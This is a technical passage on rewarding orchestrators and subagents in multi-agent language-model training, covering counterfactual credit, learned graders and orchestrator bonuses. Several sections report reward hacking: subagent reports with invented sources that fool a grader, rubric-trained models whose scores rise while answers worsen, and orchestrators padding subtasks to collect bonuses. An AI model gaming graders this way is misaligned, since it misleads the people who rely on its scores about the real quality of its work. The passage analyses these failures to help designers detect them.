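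*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method that starts from the Shapley value but in practice removes one worker at a time. Its credit is therefore closer to a difference reward, and requires one extra evaluation per worker in each run. SHARP adds this credit to the shared team reward and a reward for valid tool calls. The tool-call reward isn't factored, because a valid call can still be useless.

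The planner, which divides the task among the workers, receives the average of their credits, with negative credits counted as zero. This can favour fragile plans. Suppose a plan with two interchangeable workers succeeds 90% of the time, and a plan with one indispensable worker succeeds 80% of the time. Removing either interchangeable worker changes nothing, so the first plan earns no bonus. The planner will prefer the second plan if the bonus for an indispensable worker is more than an eighth of the shared reward for success.

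On four benchmarks of multi-step questions and web research, SHARP averaged 32.6%, compared with 30.8% for MATPO, a similar method that gives the planner and workers the same reward. On MuSiQue, one of the four, crediting only the planner raised the score from 47.0% to 47.6%, crediting only the workers raised it to 48.0%, and crediting both raised it to 50.8%.

The share of subagent calls that were harmful, meaning that removing them improved the result, fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. About 83% of calls had no effect. Many of these may be wasted work, but if two subagents both find an essential fact, removing either call alone would also show no effect.

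### Giving both runs the same luck

When a learner compares two messages, some of the difference comes from random choices later in the run. In the wildfire simulator, using the same random events in both runs removed this noise. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) does the same for language models with a method called TWICE.

A language model generates one token at a time, picking each at random according to the model's probabilities. TWICE does this by adding a random number to every candidate token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. With the right distribution of random numbers, this gives exactly the model's usual probabilities. TWICE labels the random numbers by turn, line and position and reuses them after the alternative message, so later turns get matching numbers even if that message is longer or shorter than the original.

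The credit is still correct on average, because each run on its own is an ordinary sample from the model. A correlation of $\rho$ between the two runs' results multiplies the variance of their difference by $1-\rho$. Surio and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.57, which removes more than half the variance.

Shared randomness helps most for decisions with small effects, where later steps often turn out identical. For the message that raises the success rate from 75% to 78%, a learner needs about 1,080 independent pairs of runs to get the sign of the effect right 95% of the time. If, with shared randomness, the message helps in 6% of pairs, hurts in 3% and makes no difference in the rest, about 270 pairs are enough.

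Surio and colleagues tested TWICE on single search agents, not teams. They estimated the true credit of 1,036 decisions from 128 runs each. Among decisions with a non-negligible effect, TWICE gave credit with the wrong sign 6.9% of the time, compared with 21.7% for a method that used fresh randomness. After training a 3-billion-parameter model, the average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was 42.7% with TWICE, 40.3% with fresh randomness and 37.4% with GRPO. Both counterfactual methods generated 1.7 times as many tokens as GRPO. Doubling GRPO's runs raised its accuracy to only 38.1%, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

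C3 could also share randomness among its continuations. If the correlation were as high in a team, four continuations per message would be about as informative as nine independent ones. But the correlation would probably be lower in long runs with many agents, because the two runs have more chances to diverge.

### What the continuations cost

Consider a run with 10 decision points, and suppose the learner tries 4 alternatives at each, with 4 continuations per alternative. That takes

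$$10\times4\times4=160\text{ continuations.}$$

A continuation from the first decision point needs nine more messages, and one from the last needs none. The continuations take 720 messages in total and the alternatives add 40, which makes 760, compared with 10 in the original run. Starting every continuation from the beginning would take 1,600 messages.

The number of messages grows roughly with the square of the run's length. With 100 decision points, the same procedure needs 1,600 continuations and 79,600 messages.

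In short runs, the learner can save work by reusing messages. Chen and colleagues had the Reasoner write two plans and the Actor write four solutions to each. Each solution was both an alternative to the Actor's other solutions and a continuation of the Reasoner's plan. This gave eight final results from 10 messages, whereas eight separate runs would need 16. In the version with longer messages, training took 120 million tokens with C3 and 192 million with multi-agent PPO. This kind of tree doesn't scale to long runs, because four branches at each of ten decision points would lead to more than a million final results.

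The number of tokens needed rises quickly in longer tasks, such as software work. In one set-up that Zhang cites, an agent averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If every turn were a decision point and the tokens were spread evenly, crediting a single run with four alternatives per turn and four continuations of each would take about 66 million tokens. That is more than half of what C3 used to train the two-agent team with longer messages. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reportedly coordinates up to 300 subagents over 4,000 steps. Treating each step as a decision point in the same way would require 64,000 continuations for one run.

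So in long tasks a learner has to choose which decisions to examine. It can treat a subagent's whole report as one message and ignore the individual tool calls behind it, at the price of not knowing which calls made the report good. TWICE keeps single turns but samples among them. It tests each with a probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{predicted chance that the results differ}}{\text{cost of the continuation}}},$$

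up to a maximum of 1, and divides the resulting credit by that probability, which keeps the credit correct on average. On the same budget, testing turns without regard to cost or likely effect lowered the final accuracy by 0.8 points.

### Tools that change the world

A recorded tool result is useful only if the alternative leads to the same tool call. If a new message makes a subagent search for something else, the program has to run the new search. This is easy with a fixed collection of documents, but pages on the live web may have changed since the original run. Surio and colleagues suggest saving web results so that repeated calls in the same training step return the same answer. They also tested TWICE with an unreliable search tool that had a 30% chance of replacing each passage. The correlation between paired runs fell from 0.57 to 0.36, but TWICE still beat the version with fresh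 randomness by 1.7 points.

Tools that act on the world are harder to handle. Chen and colleagues require a log of each call's side effects, but restoring the state also means undoing those effects. For a coding team, the program can copy the files and databases before each decision point and run every continuation in a separate copy. It can't copy a customer who has received an email or a bank that has made a payment. Running 160 continuations with live tools could send 160 emails, and the customer would remember the earlier ones. A simulated customer avoids this, but the accuracy of the credit then depends on the accuracy of the simulation. Without a simulation, the designer has to stop each continuation before the irreversible step and estimate the rest, for instance with a learned grader.

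## Can a learned grader stand in for the whole-task result?

Running the rest of the team gives reliable credit, but it takes a lot of compute in long tasks and is impractical when a tool sends real emails or payments. A learned grader is a model that scores a subagent's output directly, given its input. If it ranks outputs in the same order as the team reward, a designer can compare a hundred versions of a report without running the rest of the team for each one.

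A grader can guide both training and search. In *MASPRM* (2025), a grader scores partial transcripts of a team's work, and the search uses the scores to decide which transcripts to continue. With 7-billion-parameter graders and a tree search, this method was 4.1 to 14.5 points more accurate on four benchmarks than using a grader that scores finished answers.

### One grader for each component

In *OPTIMAS*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) train a separate grader for each of a system's components, such as a language model or a search tool. One of their test systems answers questions that need facts from several documents. Its components rewrite the question, extract key information, retrieve passages, write a hint and then answer.

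To train the grader for component $k$, Optimas runs the system up to that component and has it produce two candidate outputs for the same input $x$. It then runs the later components from each candidate. The candidate that leads to the higher estimated team reward gets the label $y^+$, and the other gets $y^-$. The grader's score $r_k$ is trained to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+)-r_k(x,y^-)\big)\right],\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

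This loss is small when the better output has a much higher score. It depends only on the gap between two scores for the same input, so adding a bonus that depends only on the input doesn't change it. Similarly, a factored reward stays factored if we add a term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

Optimas then picks a component at random and improves it using only that component's grader. If the component has a prompt, Optimas tries a few rewrites and keeps the one whose outputs score highest on average. It trains small language models by reinforcement learning on the grader's scores, and it chooses between models or settings by sampling the higher-scoring ones more often.

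### How alignment differs from factoredness

Wu and colleagues call a grader aligned if, for every input and any two outputs $y$ and $y'$,

$$r_k(x,y)\ge r_k(x,y')\ \Longrightarrow\ \mathbb{E}[G\mid y]\ge\mathbb{E}[G\mid y'].$$

A higher local score must therefore mean at least as high an expected team reward, so an output with a strictly higher expected team reward must also get a strictly higher score.

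Unlike factoredness, alignment allows different local scores for outputs that earn the same team reward. An aligned grader can therefore give a better report a higher score even when the other subagents have already secured a pass. But a grader that gives every output the same score is aligned only if all the outputs earn the same team reward.

Alignment also averages over what the later components do, including how they respond to the output, but it holds fixed the outputs of components that don't depend on component $k$. If the two search agents work in parallel, a grader that sees only agent 1's input and output can't always rank the sources correctly, and neither can any purely local reward.

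Wu and colleagues prove that training produces an aligned grader under certain conditions. The chance that an output is labeled better must rise with its lead in expected team reward, following the same S-shaped curve as the loss. The grader must also reach the exact minimum of the loss. Real graders learn from limited data and make mistakes, so the proof explains why the method should work but doesn't guarantee that any particular grader is aligned.

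### Why graders drift

Even a perfectly aligned grader is aligned only with the system as it currently behaves. Suppose agent 2 now acts after agent 1 but still can't see which source agent 1 read. While agent 2 chooses at random, the team finds 13 facts on average if agent 1 reads A and 11 if it reads B, so an aligned grader scores A higher. But once agent 2 reads A more than five times in eight, B becomes the better choice for agent 1. If agent 2 learns to read A three times in four, for example, the averages become 11.5 for A and 13.5 for B, but the old grader still scores A higher.

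A change to one component can also give later components inputs unlike those in their graders' training data. Those graders may then score the later components' outputs inaccurately.

After each accepted change, Optimas therefore collects a small batch of new pairs from the changed system and trains the graders further. It also mixes in stored pairs from earlier versions. This makes training more stable, although some of the old labels may no longer be right. In a test on the question-answering system, using more than 20 new inputs per update didn't improve the final result.

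Optimas also tests each change by running the whole system on 20 validation examples, and keeps the change only if the total team reward rises. This catches large mistakes by the grader but not small ones. Suppose a change alters the result on four of the 20 examples and is equally likely to help or hurt each time. It will help on at least three of the four, and so pass the test, 31% of the time. Optimas reuses the same 20 examples throughout, so it may also favor changes that happen to suit them.

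Wu and colleagues prove that the method converges to a component-wise maximum, where no change to a single component raises the expected team reward. The proof assumes that each update finds the best version of its component and that this version is unique.

This guarantee is weak. For example, the two coding agents would keep the old data format, because an aligned grader must give a lower score when only one of them switches, and the validation check would also reject that switch.

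### How well do the graders agree with the team reward?

Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems. They measured agreement as the share of output pairs in which the output with the higher expected team reward also got the higher score. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o 20 examples and prompted it to score the outputs. The last two columns show each system's final score under Optimas and the best score from any other method or the unoptimised system (higher is better).

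| System | Agreement, GPT-4o judge | Agreement, Optimas grader | Best other score | Optimas score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 51.3% | 84.9% | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 49.5% | 65.3% | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical retrieval | 54.4% | 76.6% | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Multi-document questions | 50.0% | 72.4% | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Code generation | 42.5% | 90.6% | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| Average | 49.5% | 78.0% | | |

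The GPT-4o judge did no better than chance. A newer model might do better, but this result shows that a judge can look sensible without tracking the team reward. Even a trained predictor can do badly, as Chen and colleagues found with their critic.

Wu and colleagues report that Optimas improves on the best baseline by an average of 11.9% in relative terms, but their calculation doesn't use the highest competing score for product recommendation and code generation. Using the highest scores in the table, the average is about 10.6%. On those two systems, Optimas leads by only about two test items, out of 99 and 70. The retrieval and multi-document results are stronger.

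Higher agreement didn't always bring a larger gain. The code-generation grader had the highest agreement, but its system improved less than the retrieval system. Some components have less room to improve. To isolate the grader's effect, Wu and colleagues took one component from the recommendation system and one from the multi-document system and optimised each with graders of varying quality. In both cases, graders that agreed more often with the team reward led to better final results. This is good evidence that agreement matters, but two components are too few to predict how much a given increase in agreement would improve the result.

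The graders needed little data. Agreement on the multi-document system was 65.5% with an eighth of the training pairs and about 71% with the full set. Graders built on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all scored between 70% and 73%.

For product recommendation, Optimas used the equivalent of about 313 full runs, of which 120 went to training the graders, 100 to updating them and 93 to validation. Ordinary policy-gradient training used more than three times as much data and scored lower.

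By this accounting, each training pair took two runs, one per output, so many of the labels were probably wrong. Suppose one output leads to success 60% of the time and the other 40%. If each is run once and the results differ, the worse output is labeled as better 31% of the time. A grader can still learn from such labels because the errors partly cancel over many pairs.

A well-aligned grader also learns the quirks of the team reward. The multi-document system's score penalises extra words in an answer. Its grader learned to score shorter outputs higher, and the optimised prompt then told the component to be brief.

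### Looking for outputs that pass locally but fail the team

A designer can also prompt a judge to look beyond a single agent's output. *MASPO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) optimises the prompts of a whole team without using correct answers. A judge model compares the outputs from each new prompt with those from the old one. The new prompt scores 0.4 if the agent's own output is better, up to 0.4 if the next agents' outputs are better, and 0.2 if the team's final answer is better.

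This score isn't factored even if every judgment is correct, because a prompt that improves the agent's own output and the next agent's output earns 0.8 even when it makes the final answer worse. But the method also collects misalignment cases, where the agent's own output improved but either the final answer or a later agent's output did not. It gives the model that writes new prompts up to three of these cases at a time, so that the model can repair the failure.

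These cases show where a local grade goes wrong, but they aren't all harmful. A better intermediate output also counts as misaligned if the final answer was already as good as it could be. Because the same model grades every stage, the search can also miss a case where that model rates a wrong final answer as an improvement.

On six benchmarks, a team of four agents working in sequence averaged 65.3% with its original prompts and 70.4% with MASPO. When the judge evaluated only each agent's own output, the average fell to 67.8%, with lower scores on all six benchmarks. The evidence for showing misalignment cases is weaker. Without them, the average fell to 69.7%, but only because the team got 11 fewer of 198 questions right on GPQA, a difficult science benchmark. The average on the other five benchmarks rose slightly.

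MASPO's scores drift as well. An agent's high-scoring prompts were scored with earlier versions of the other agents, so the method rescores them whenever it returns to that agent. The overlap in top-ranked prompts between consecutive rounds averaged only 0.63. Without rescoring, the team's average accuracy fell to 68.5%.

### Scoring every action with a coach

In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) train agents directly on a language model's judgments. In their method, MAPPA, the model acts as a "coach" that scores each action from 0 to 10 based on the agent's role, input, output and any tool results. The coach receives the correct answer or the measured result only when scoring the last agent's final action.

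In a data-science team, one agent prepares the data, another trains a predictive model and an analyst produces the predictions. If the analyst's program crashes because a data file is missing, the coach can blame the agent that should have saved it. The agents can therefore learn from a failed run, whereas a pass-or-fail team reward would give them all the same zero. But the coach only infers the cause, and nobody reran the team with the file saved to see whether it would have succeeded.

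The accuracy of a team using Qwen3-4B rose from 49.2% to 66.7% on 30 competition mathematics problems. This result comes from one training run, and the researchers chose the checkpoint that scored best on those same problems, which probably inflates the gain. They also didn't compare the coach's scores with a shared team reward, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better credit assignment.

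The data-science results were less stable. The share of successful runs on classification tasks rose from 43.8% to 56.2%, then fell back to 43.8% with further training. On regression tasks, where the system predicts a number, it rose from 62.5% to 87.5% and stayed there. The coach gave regression work higher scores throughout, by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit the difference.

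A simple preference for regression is unlikely to be the full explanation. The agents can't choose their tasks, and a bonus that depends only on the task doesn't change the ranking of actions or the average policy gradient. The bias would matter if, for example, the coach also distinguished good from bad work more sharply on regression tasks. The agents also succeeded more often on regression from the start, so the higher scores may have been partly deserved. Classification success fell by two runs out of 16, which could easily be chance.

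### How to measure a grader's degree of factoredness

Before training on a subagent's grader, a designer can estimate how often it agrees with the team reward. The following procedure is for a team that a program can restart from recorded text.

1. Run the current team on a sample of realistic tasks that played no part in training the grader, and stop each run when the subagent is about to write its report.
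2. Have the subagent write two reports from the same context, and record the grader's score for each.
3. Run several continuations from each report and average the team reward.
4. Count how often the report with the higher score also has the higher average team reward, and record ties separately.

This gives the degree of factoredness with respect to the expected team reward, averaged over the situations the team actually meets.

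Suppose a designer does this for 200 tasks, with 16 continuations per report and a pass-or-fail team reward. In 40 pairs the two reports lead to the same pass rate. In the other 160, the grader agrees with the team reward 120 times. Agreement is therefore 75% without the ties, or 60% by the formula given earlier, which counts ties as failures. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the 75% is

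$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{160}}\approx 0.034,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 82%. Halving its width would take four times as many pairs. Taking many pairs from a few tasks would help less, because the grader tends to make the same mistake repeatedly on the same task.

This interval doesn't correct for errors in the team results. If the two reports have true pass rates of 60% and 50%, and each is continued 16 times, the worse report will have the higher measured pass rate in about a quarter of the cases that don't tie. Such errors pull the grader's measured agreement towards 50%. For example, if 10% of the comparisons are wrong, a grader whose true agreement is 81% will have a measured agreement of 75%, and a perfect grader will have 90%.

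The designer can estimate these errors by running a second set of continuations. If each set is wrong on 10% of pairs, independently and with the same chance for every pair, the two sets will agree on

$$0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$$

of them. The main test above takes 6,400 continuations, and a second set doubles that. This is a lot of work, but the designer can then use the grader on many more outputs, at least until the team changes enough to require a new test.

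The agreement rate also counts small and large mistakes equally. Suppose the grader's choice raises the pass rate by 5 points in each of the 120 pairs where it is right, and lowers it by 20 points in each of the 40 where it is wrong. The gains total 600 points and the losses 800, so always following the grader would be worse than always doing the opposite, despite 75% agreement. The designer should also calculate the average change in team reward from choosing the report with the higher score.

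### Why a high average can mislead

Random pairs show how the grader scores the reports the subagent writes now, but training makes high-scoring reports more common, including any that the grader scores highly by mistake.

Suppose 1% of a subagent's reports contain an invented source that makes them look thorough. The grader scores these reports above all others, but an invented source damages the team's result more than any other flaw. The grader ranks a pair of reports incorrectly only when exactly one of them contains an invented source, so it agrees with the team reward on 98% of random pairs.

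If the designer picks the highest-scoring of 100 reports, that report has a 63% chance of containing an invented source. Reinforcement learning on the grader's scores makes such reports more common with each update.

| Reports with an invented source | Agreement on random pairs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 98% |

In the last row, agreement has returned to 98% even though nearly every report now harms the team. Honest reports have become so rare that random pairs hardly ever include one. A designer who repeats the agreement test during training can therefore miss the problem unless they also check the team's results.

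One of Wu and colleagues' tests has a mild version of this problem. They tried seven settings for the number of retrieved passages in the multi-document system, and recorded the average local score and the average team result for each. The two measures put 17 of the 21 possible pairs of settings in the same order, or 81%. But one of the four disagreements is over the two best settings. The local score is highest with five passages, while the team result is highest with ten. An optimiser that maximised the local score would therefore choose five passages, which would lower the team's result slightly, from 0.365 to 0.360.

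*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a grader's accuracy among the best outputs, not its overall accuracy, determines how well training works. The rovers had a related problem because they spent most of their time where their local reward agreed least with the team's.

A grader's score can move far from a more trusted score when a single language model is trained on a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a judge model to check. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), both scores rose at first. The trusted score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the grader's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points.

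A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily fix this. In a medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judge models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same kind of judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The rubric left out things that mattered, so the model could score better on it while its answers got worse overall.

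A designer who uses a grader's scores for training should therefore test the grader on the subagent's highest-scoring reports as well as on random ones. Comparing new reports with some saved from before training would also expose the invented sources in the last row of the table. No sample of pairs is sure to include the next flaw the subagent exploits, so the designer should also run the whole team regularly on fresh tasks, and stop training if the grader's scores keep rising while the team's results fall.

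## How are orchestrators and subagents rewarded in current training?

Reruns like C3's and trained graders like Optimas's take extra work, and many methods for training teams of language models use simpler rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* classifies 51 of its 84 papers and systems by the kind of reward they use. Fifteen combine several kinds, 10 give every agent the same reward, 7 reward the orchestration itself (for example, how well the orchestrator split the work) and 6 rely on a verifier. The other 13 reward individual agents, roles, debates or single steps. The survey's entries were picked by hand, so the counts indicate what researchers have tried, not how common each design is.

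### One outcome reward for every agent

MAGRPO, one of the methods that C3's developers compared it with, gives every agent the team reward. As *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes it, the team attempts the same task $K$ times. If $R^{(k)}_t$ is the team reward that run $k$ collects from turn $t$ onward, every agent in that run gets the advantage

$$A^{(k)}_t=R^{(k)}_t-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}R^{(j)}_t.$$

A higher team reward always raises the run's advantage, so this reward is factored, but it is noisy. A better estimate of the return can reduce the noise without changing the reward. Amato reports that MAGRPO did about as well as two methods with trained critics on short tasks with frequent rewards, but that a central critic did considerably better on long tasks with rare rewards.

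Standard GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, show that this can destabilise a team whose agents don't all act in every run. Their method keeps the shared reward $R$ but replaces the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ with separate values for each agent $i$, calculated only from the steps where that agent acted:

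$$\text{GRPO: }\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}\qquad\qquad\text{Dr. MAS: }\frac{R-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Suppose a team calls its search agent in 20% of its runs on a question. The team succeeds in half of those runs and in all the others, so its overall success rate is 90%. The search agent's advantage is +0.33 for a success and −3 for a failure under GRPO, compared with +1 and −1 under Dr. MAS. The constant offset in GRPO's advantages cancels out on average, as with any baseline, but the search agent's average squared advantage is 4.6 times as large under GRPO as under Dr. MAS.

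Feng and colleagues tested this on a team in which a verifier decides whether to call a search agent or have an answer agent reply. The table gives average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Model size | Do the agents share weights? | GRPO | Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Yes | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| 3 billion parameters | No | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion parameters | Yes | 41.5 | 42.5 |
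| 7 billion parameters | No | 28.0 | 43.8 |

In the last row, the GRPO team learned to stop calling the search agent and did much worse than a single 7-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO, which scored 42.1. Both columns use the same factored reward, so a factored reward can still fail badly if the updates are too noisy. The paper's reported gain of 15.2% on search is a relative average, and about three quarters of it comes from the setting in the last row. The gains in the other three settings are between 1 and 2.4 points.

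### A local penalty for format

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JADE*, add one local term to a shared reward. A planner chooses a workflow for each question from a set of executors, which can split the question, rewrite it, select documents or write an answer. The team reward is

$$G=F_1-\alpha\,\frac{\text{rounds}}{3}-\beta\,\frac{\text{retrievals}}{3},$$

where $F_1$ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the words of the final answer match the correct one. An agent that breaks its required output format also loses 1 point.

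This penalty is very easy to learn from because it depends only on the agent's own message. It conflicts with the team reward only when a badly formatted message would have helped the team. That should be rare if the program running the workflow can't read such messages.

The penalty terms caused more trouble. With $\alpha=\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 0.2 for three rounds with three retrievals and about 0.07 for one round with one retrieval. The longer search therefore has to raise $F_1$ by more than 0.13 to increase the reward. Around step 100 of training, the system switched abruptly to one retrieval and one answer, and its answers got much worse. Dividing the credit differently probably wouldn't have helped, because the team reward itself penalized searching too heavily.

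### A separate reward for each role

*UnityMAS-O* (2026) introduces a training framework that lets designers write a different reward for each role. Two of its four example workflows use the final $F_1$ plus format penalties as the reward, much like JADE. In a third, agents write a program in up to three rounds. A planner and a coder produce a first version, a verifier runs the tests, and a reflector suggests changes for the planner and coder in the next round. The rewards are as follows, where $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the verifier's scores after each round.

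| Agents | Reward |
|---|---|
| First planner and coder | $s_0$ |
| First reflector, second planner and coder | $s_1-s_0$ |
| Second reflector, third planner and coder | $s_2-s_1$ |

Whether these rewards are factored depends on how the learner adds them up. Suppose one first draft passes 60% of the tests but is hard to repair, while another passes 50% and leads to a program that passes them all. If the learner credits each message only with its own reward, the coder will prefer the first draft. If it adds up the coder's rewards over the whole run without discounting, the total is

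$$s_0+(s_1-s_0)+(s_2-s_1)=s_2,$$

which is the final score. The reflector's total is $s_2-s_0$. This is a difference reward in which the counterfactual is to stop after the first draft, and it needs no rerun because the verifier has already scored that draft. UnityMAS-O's stated objective adds up each role's discounted rewards, so it should be close to factored if the discount is small.

The fourth workflow searches repeatedly and rewrites its answer after each search. Its planner earns only the $F_1$ of the first answer. That reward isn't factored, since the planner gets nothing for a plan that produces a poor first answer but leads to a better final one.

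By the best checkpoints, training had raised the share of programs that passed every held-out test from 25.5% to 68.6% with 4-billion-parameter models and from 29.0% to 73.8% with 8-billion-parameter models. These results show that the team can learn from role rewards, but the study included no coding team with a shared reward for comparison.

### Adding a local grade to the team's result

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, train a main agent and a subagent that searches the web for it. Their method, M-GRPO, pays the main agent 0.1 for a valid format and 0.9 for a correct answer. The subagent's reward is

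$$0.1\,r_{\text{format}}+0.4\,r_{\text{correct}}+0.5\,r_{\text{expert}},$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the main agent's score for correctness and $r_{\text{expert}}$ is a language model's grade for the subagent's work. An invalid format earns either agent 0.

Hong and colleagues call the balance between 0.4 and 0.5 crucial. They argue that putting more weight on the team's result would punish good subagents for mistakes made elsewhere, while putting more on the grade would let subagents improve in ways that don't help the answer. Their ablations test which agents to train and how to align the runs, but they don't test other weights.

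The mixture isn't factored, because a change that lowers the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points still increases the average reward if it raises the grade by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The grade also has more influence in practice than its weight alone would give it, because one report usually affects its own grade more than the final answer. Suppose a better report raises the grade by 0.1 and the chance of success by 3 percentage points. The grade then adds 0.05 to the average reward and the team's result adds 0.012, so about 80% of the incentive comes from the grade.

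Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, use a similar sum,

$$r_i=\alpha\,r^{\text{team}}+r_i^{\text{local}},$$

with $\alpha=1$ and no tuning. In their coding team, the team reward is the share of reference tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is its own code's pass rate, which agrees closely with the team's goal. The tester's local reward is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes. This discourages wrong tests but not useless ones. Suppose a trivial test is always right, while a harder test is right 80% of the time and raises the final program's pass rate by 10 points. Switching to the harder test costs the tester 0.2 in local reward and gains it only 0.1 in team reward. With $\alpha$ above 2, the harder test would pay.

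### Training only the orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot, describes a method that rewards only the orchestrator. The orchestrator learns when to create subagents and what to ask of them, while the subagents stay frozen at an earlier stage of the model's training. It treats their reports as outside information, like search results. Moonshot froze the subagents because training everything together can be unstable, and because the final result is poor evidence about any one subagent, since an answer can be correct despite a subagent's bad work or wrong despite its good work. To save computation, the orchestrator trains with small subagents first, then larger ones.

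Because only one agent learns, its task reward can't conflict with a teammate's. The orchestrator's full reward is

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result and corresponds to the team reward $G$. The other two terms are temporary aids to learning.

The first, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Without it, training can end in what Moonshot calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator does everything itself. An orchestrator that delegates badly at first may get better results by working alone, and then it never practises delegating. The two coding agents stuck on the old data format had a similar problem, and the bonus helps here just as D++ helped the first rover leave a poor position.

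But the bonus also encourages spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. The second term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, is meant to prevent this by rewarding completed subtasks. It discourages the orchestrator from assigning impossible subtasks, but not trivial ones, which are the easiest to finish.

In an invented example, a user asks which of four companies makes the most reliable pump. The orchestrator can ask four subagents to investigate the companies' failure records or to look up the failure rates the companies advertise. Both plans use four subagents, so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is the same and the table leaves it out.

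| | Investigate failure records | Look up advertised rates |
|---|---|---|
| Subtasks finished | 75% | 100% |
| Chance of a correct final answer | 70% | 60% |
| Average reward with $\lambda_2=0.5$ | 1.075 | 1.10 |
| Average reward with $\lambda_2=0.2$ | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Average reward with $\lambda_2=0$ | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With $\lambda_2$ above 0.4, the orchestrator earns more reward from the trivial subtasks even though they lead to a worse answer. Moonshot reduces both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so the final reward depends only on the task result. Potential-based shaping would not need this step, because its bonuses never change which policy is best. If the orchestrator has stopped trying the harder plan by the time of the reduction, it may never learn that this plan now earns a higher reward.

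Moonshot also limits each run by its critical steps, which count only the slowest subagent in each parallel group:

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_t\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big).$$

Eight searches of 10 steps each take 80 steps in sequence, but they count as 11 if the orchestrator takes one step and then runs them in parallel. This way of counting rewards useful parallel work but doesn't discourage padding, because adding twenty parallel subagents that each take two steps would leave the count at 11.

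According to Kimi's announcement, the trained system can direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 tool calls. On wide searches, which gather many separate facts, it scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. These figures compare a team with a single agent, so they don't show how much either bonus contributed.

Kimi K2.5 may still favor parallel work after the bonus ends. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators over the same pool of subagents. K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. K2.5 scored 32.8 on average, compared with 50.5 for the best model, GPT-5.4. This is weak evidence about the reward, because the benchmark forced every orchestrator to delegate and didn't include a version of K2.5 trained without the bonus.

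Other orchestrator rewards give side goals even more weight. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adds up four scores of at most 1 each, for the correct answer, valid format, diversity and efficiency. The diversity score depends on how many calls the orchestrator makes in parallel and how many different tools it uses. A run that reaches the correct answer with one tool and no parallel calls earns 3 points, the same as a run that reaches a wrong answer with several tools in parallel, if both keep to the format and the budget.

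The main drawback of freezing subagents is that they can't adapt to the orchestrator. Hong and colleagues found that training both agents worked better than training only the main one on three web-research benchmarks. JADE averaged 53.9 on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 41.2 for MAO-ARAG, a similar system that trains only its planner.

Freezing subagents seems to hurt performance less when they are stronger. On two of those benchmarks, JADE's trained planner averaged 56.8 with GPT-4o as the frozen executor, 58.2 with its own trained 7-billion-parameter executors, and 41.1 with frozen 7-billion-parameter executors. However, another table in *JADE* gives the same 41.1 as the result before training, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 41.1 and 58.2 comes from training the executors. Moonshot's training starts with small subagents but later uses ones far larger than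 7 billion parameters, so freezing them may be reasonable.

A designer can also train subagents without rewarding them. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) trains a supervisor by reinforcement learning while keeping its subagents frozen. In a further test, it trains the subagents to imitate good examples written by a stronger model.

Less is public about other commercial systems. *Orchestration Traces* reports that, as of May 4, 2026, the published material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code covered how they run agents in parallel but not whether that coordination was trained with reinforcement learning. The survey cites a larger scale for Kimi K2.6 than for K2.5, but treats the figures as the company's description of deployment, not as evidence about training.

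### Roles that share one model

The definition of a factored reward assumes that one agent can change while the others stay the same. If a single model plays every role, training it to write better reports also changes how it plans. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer's version for groups fits this case better, because it applies to the group's joint behaviour.

Each update to a shared model combines the updates from all its roles, and the role that writes the most messages can dominate. If an orchestrator writes one plan and eight subagents each write a report, eight of the nine messages come from subagents. A grader that gives longer reports higher scores could then make the plans longer too, even though plans aren't rewarded for length.

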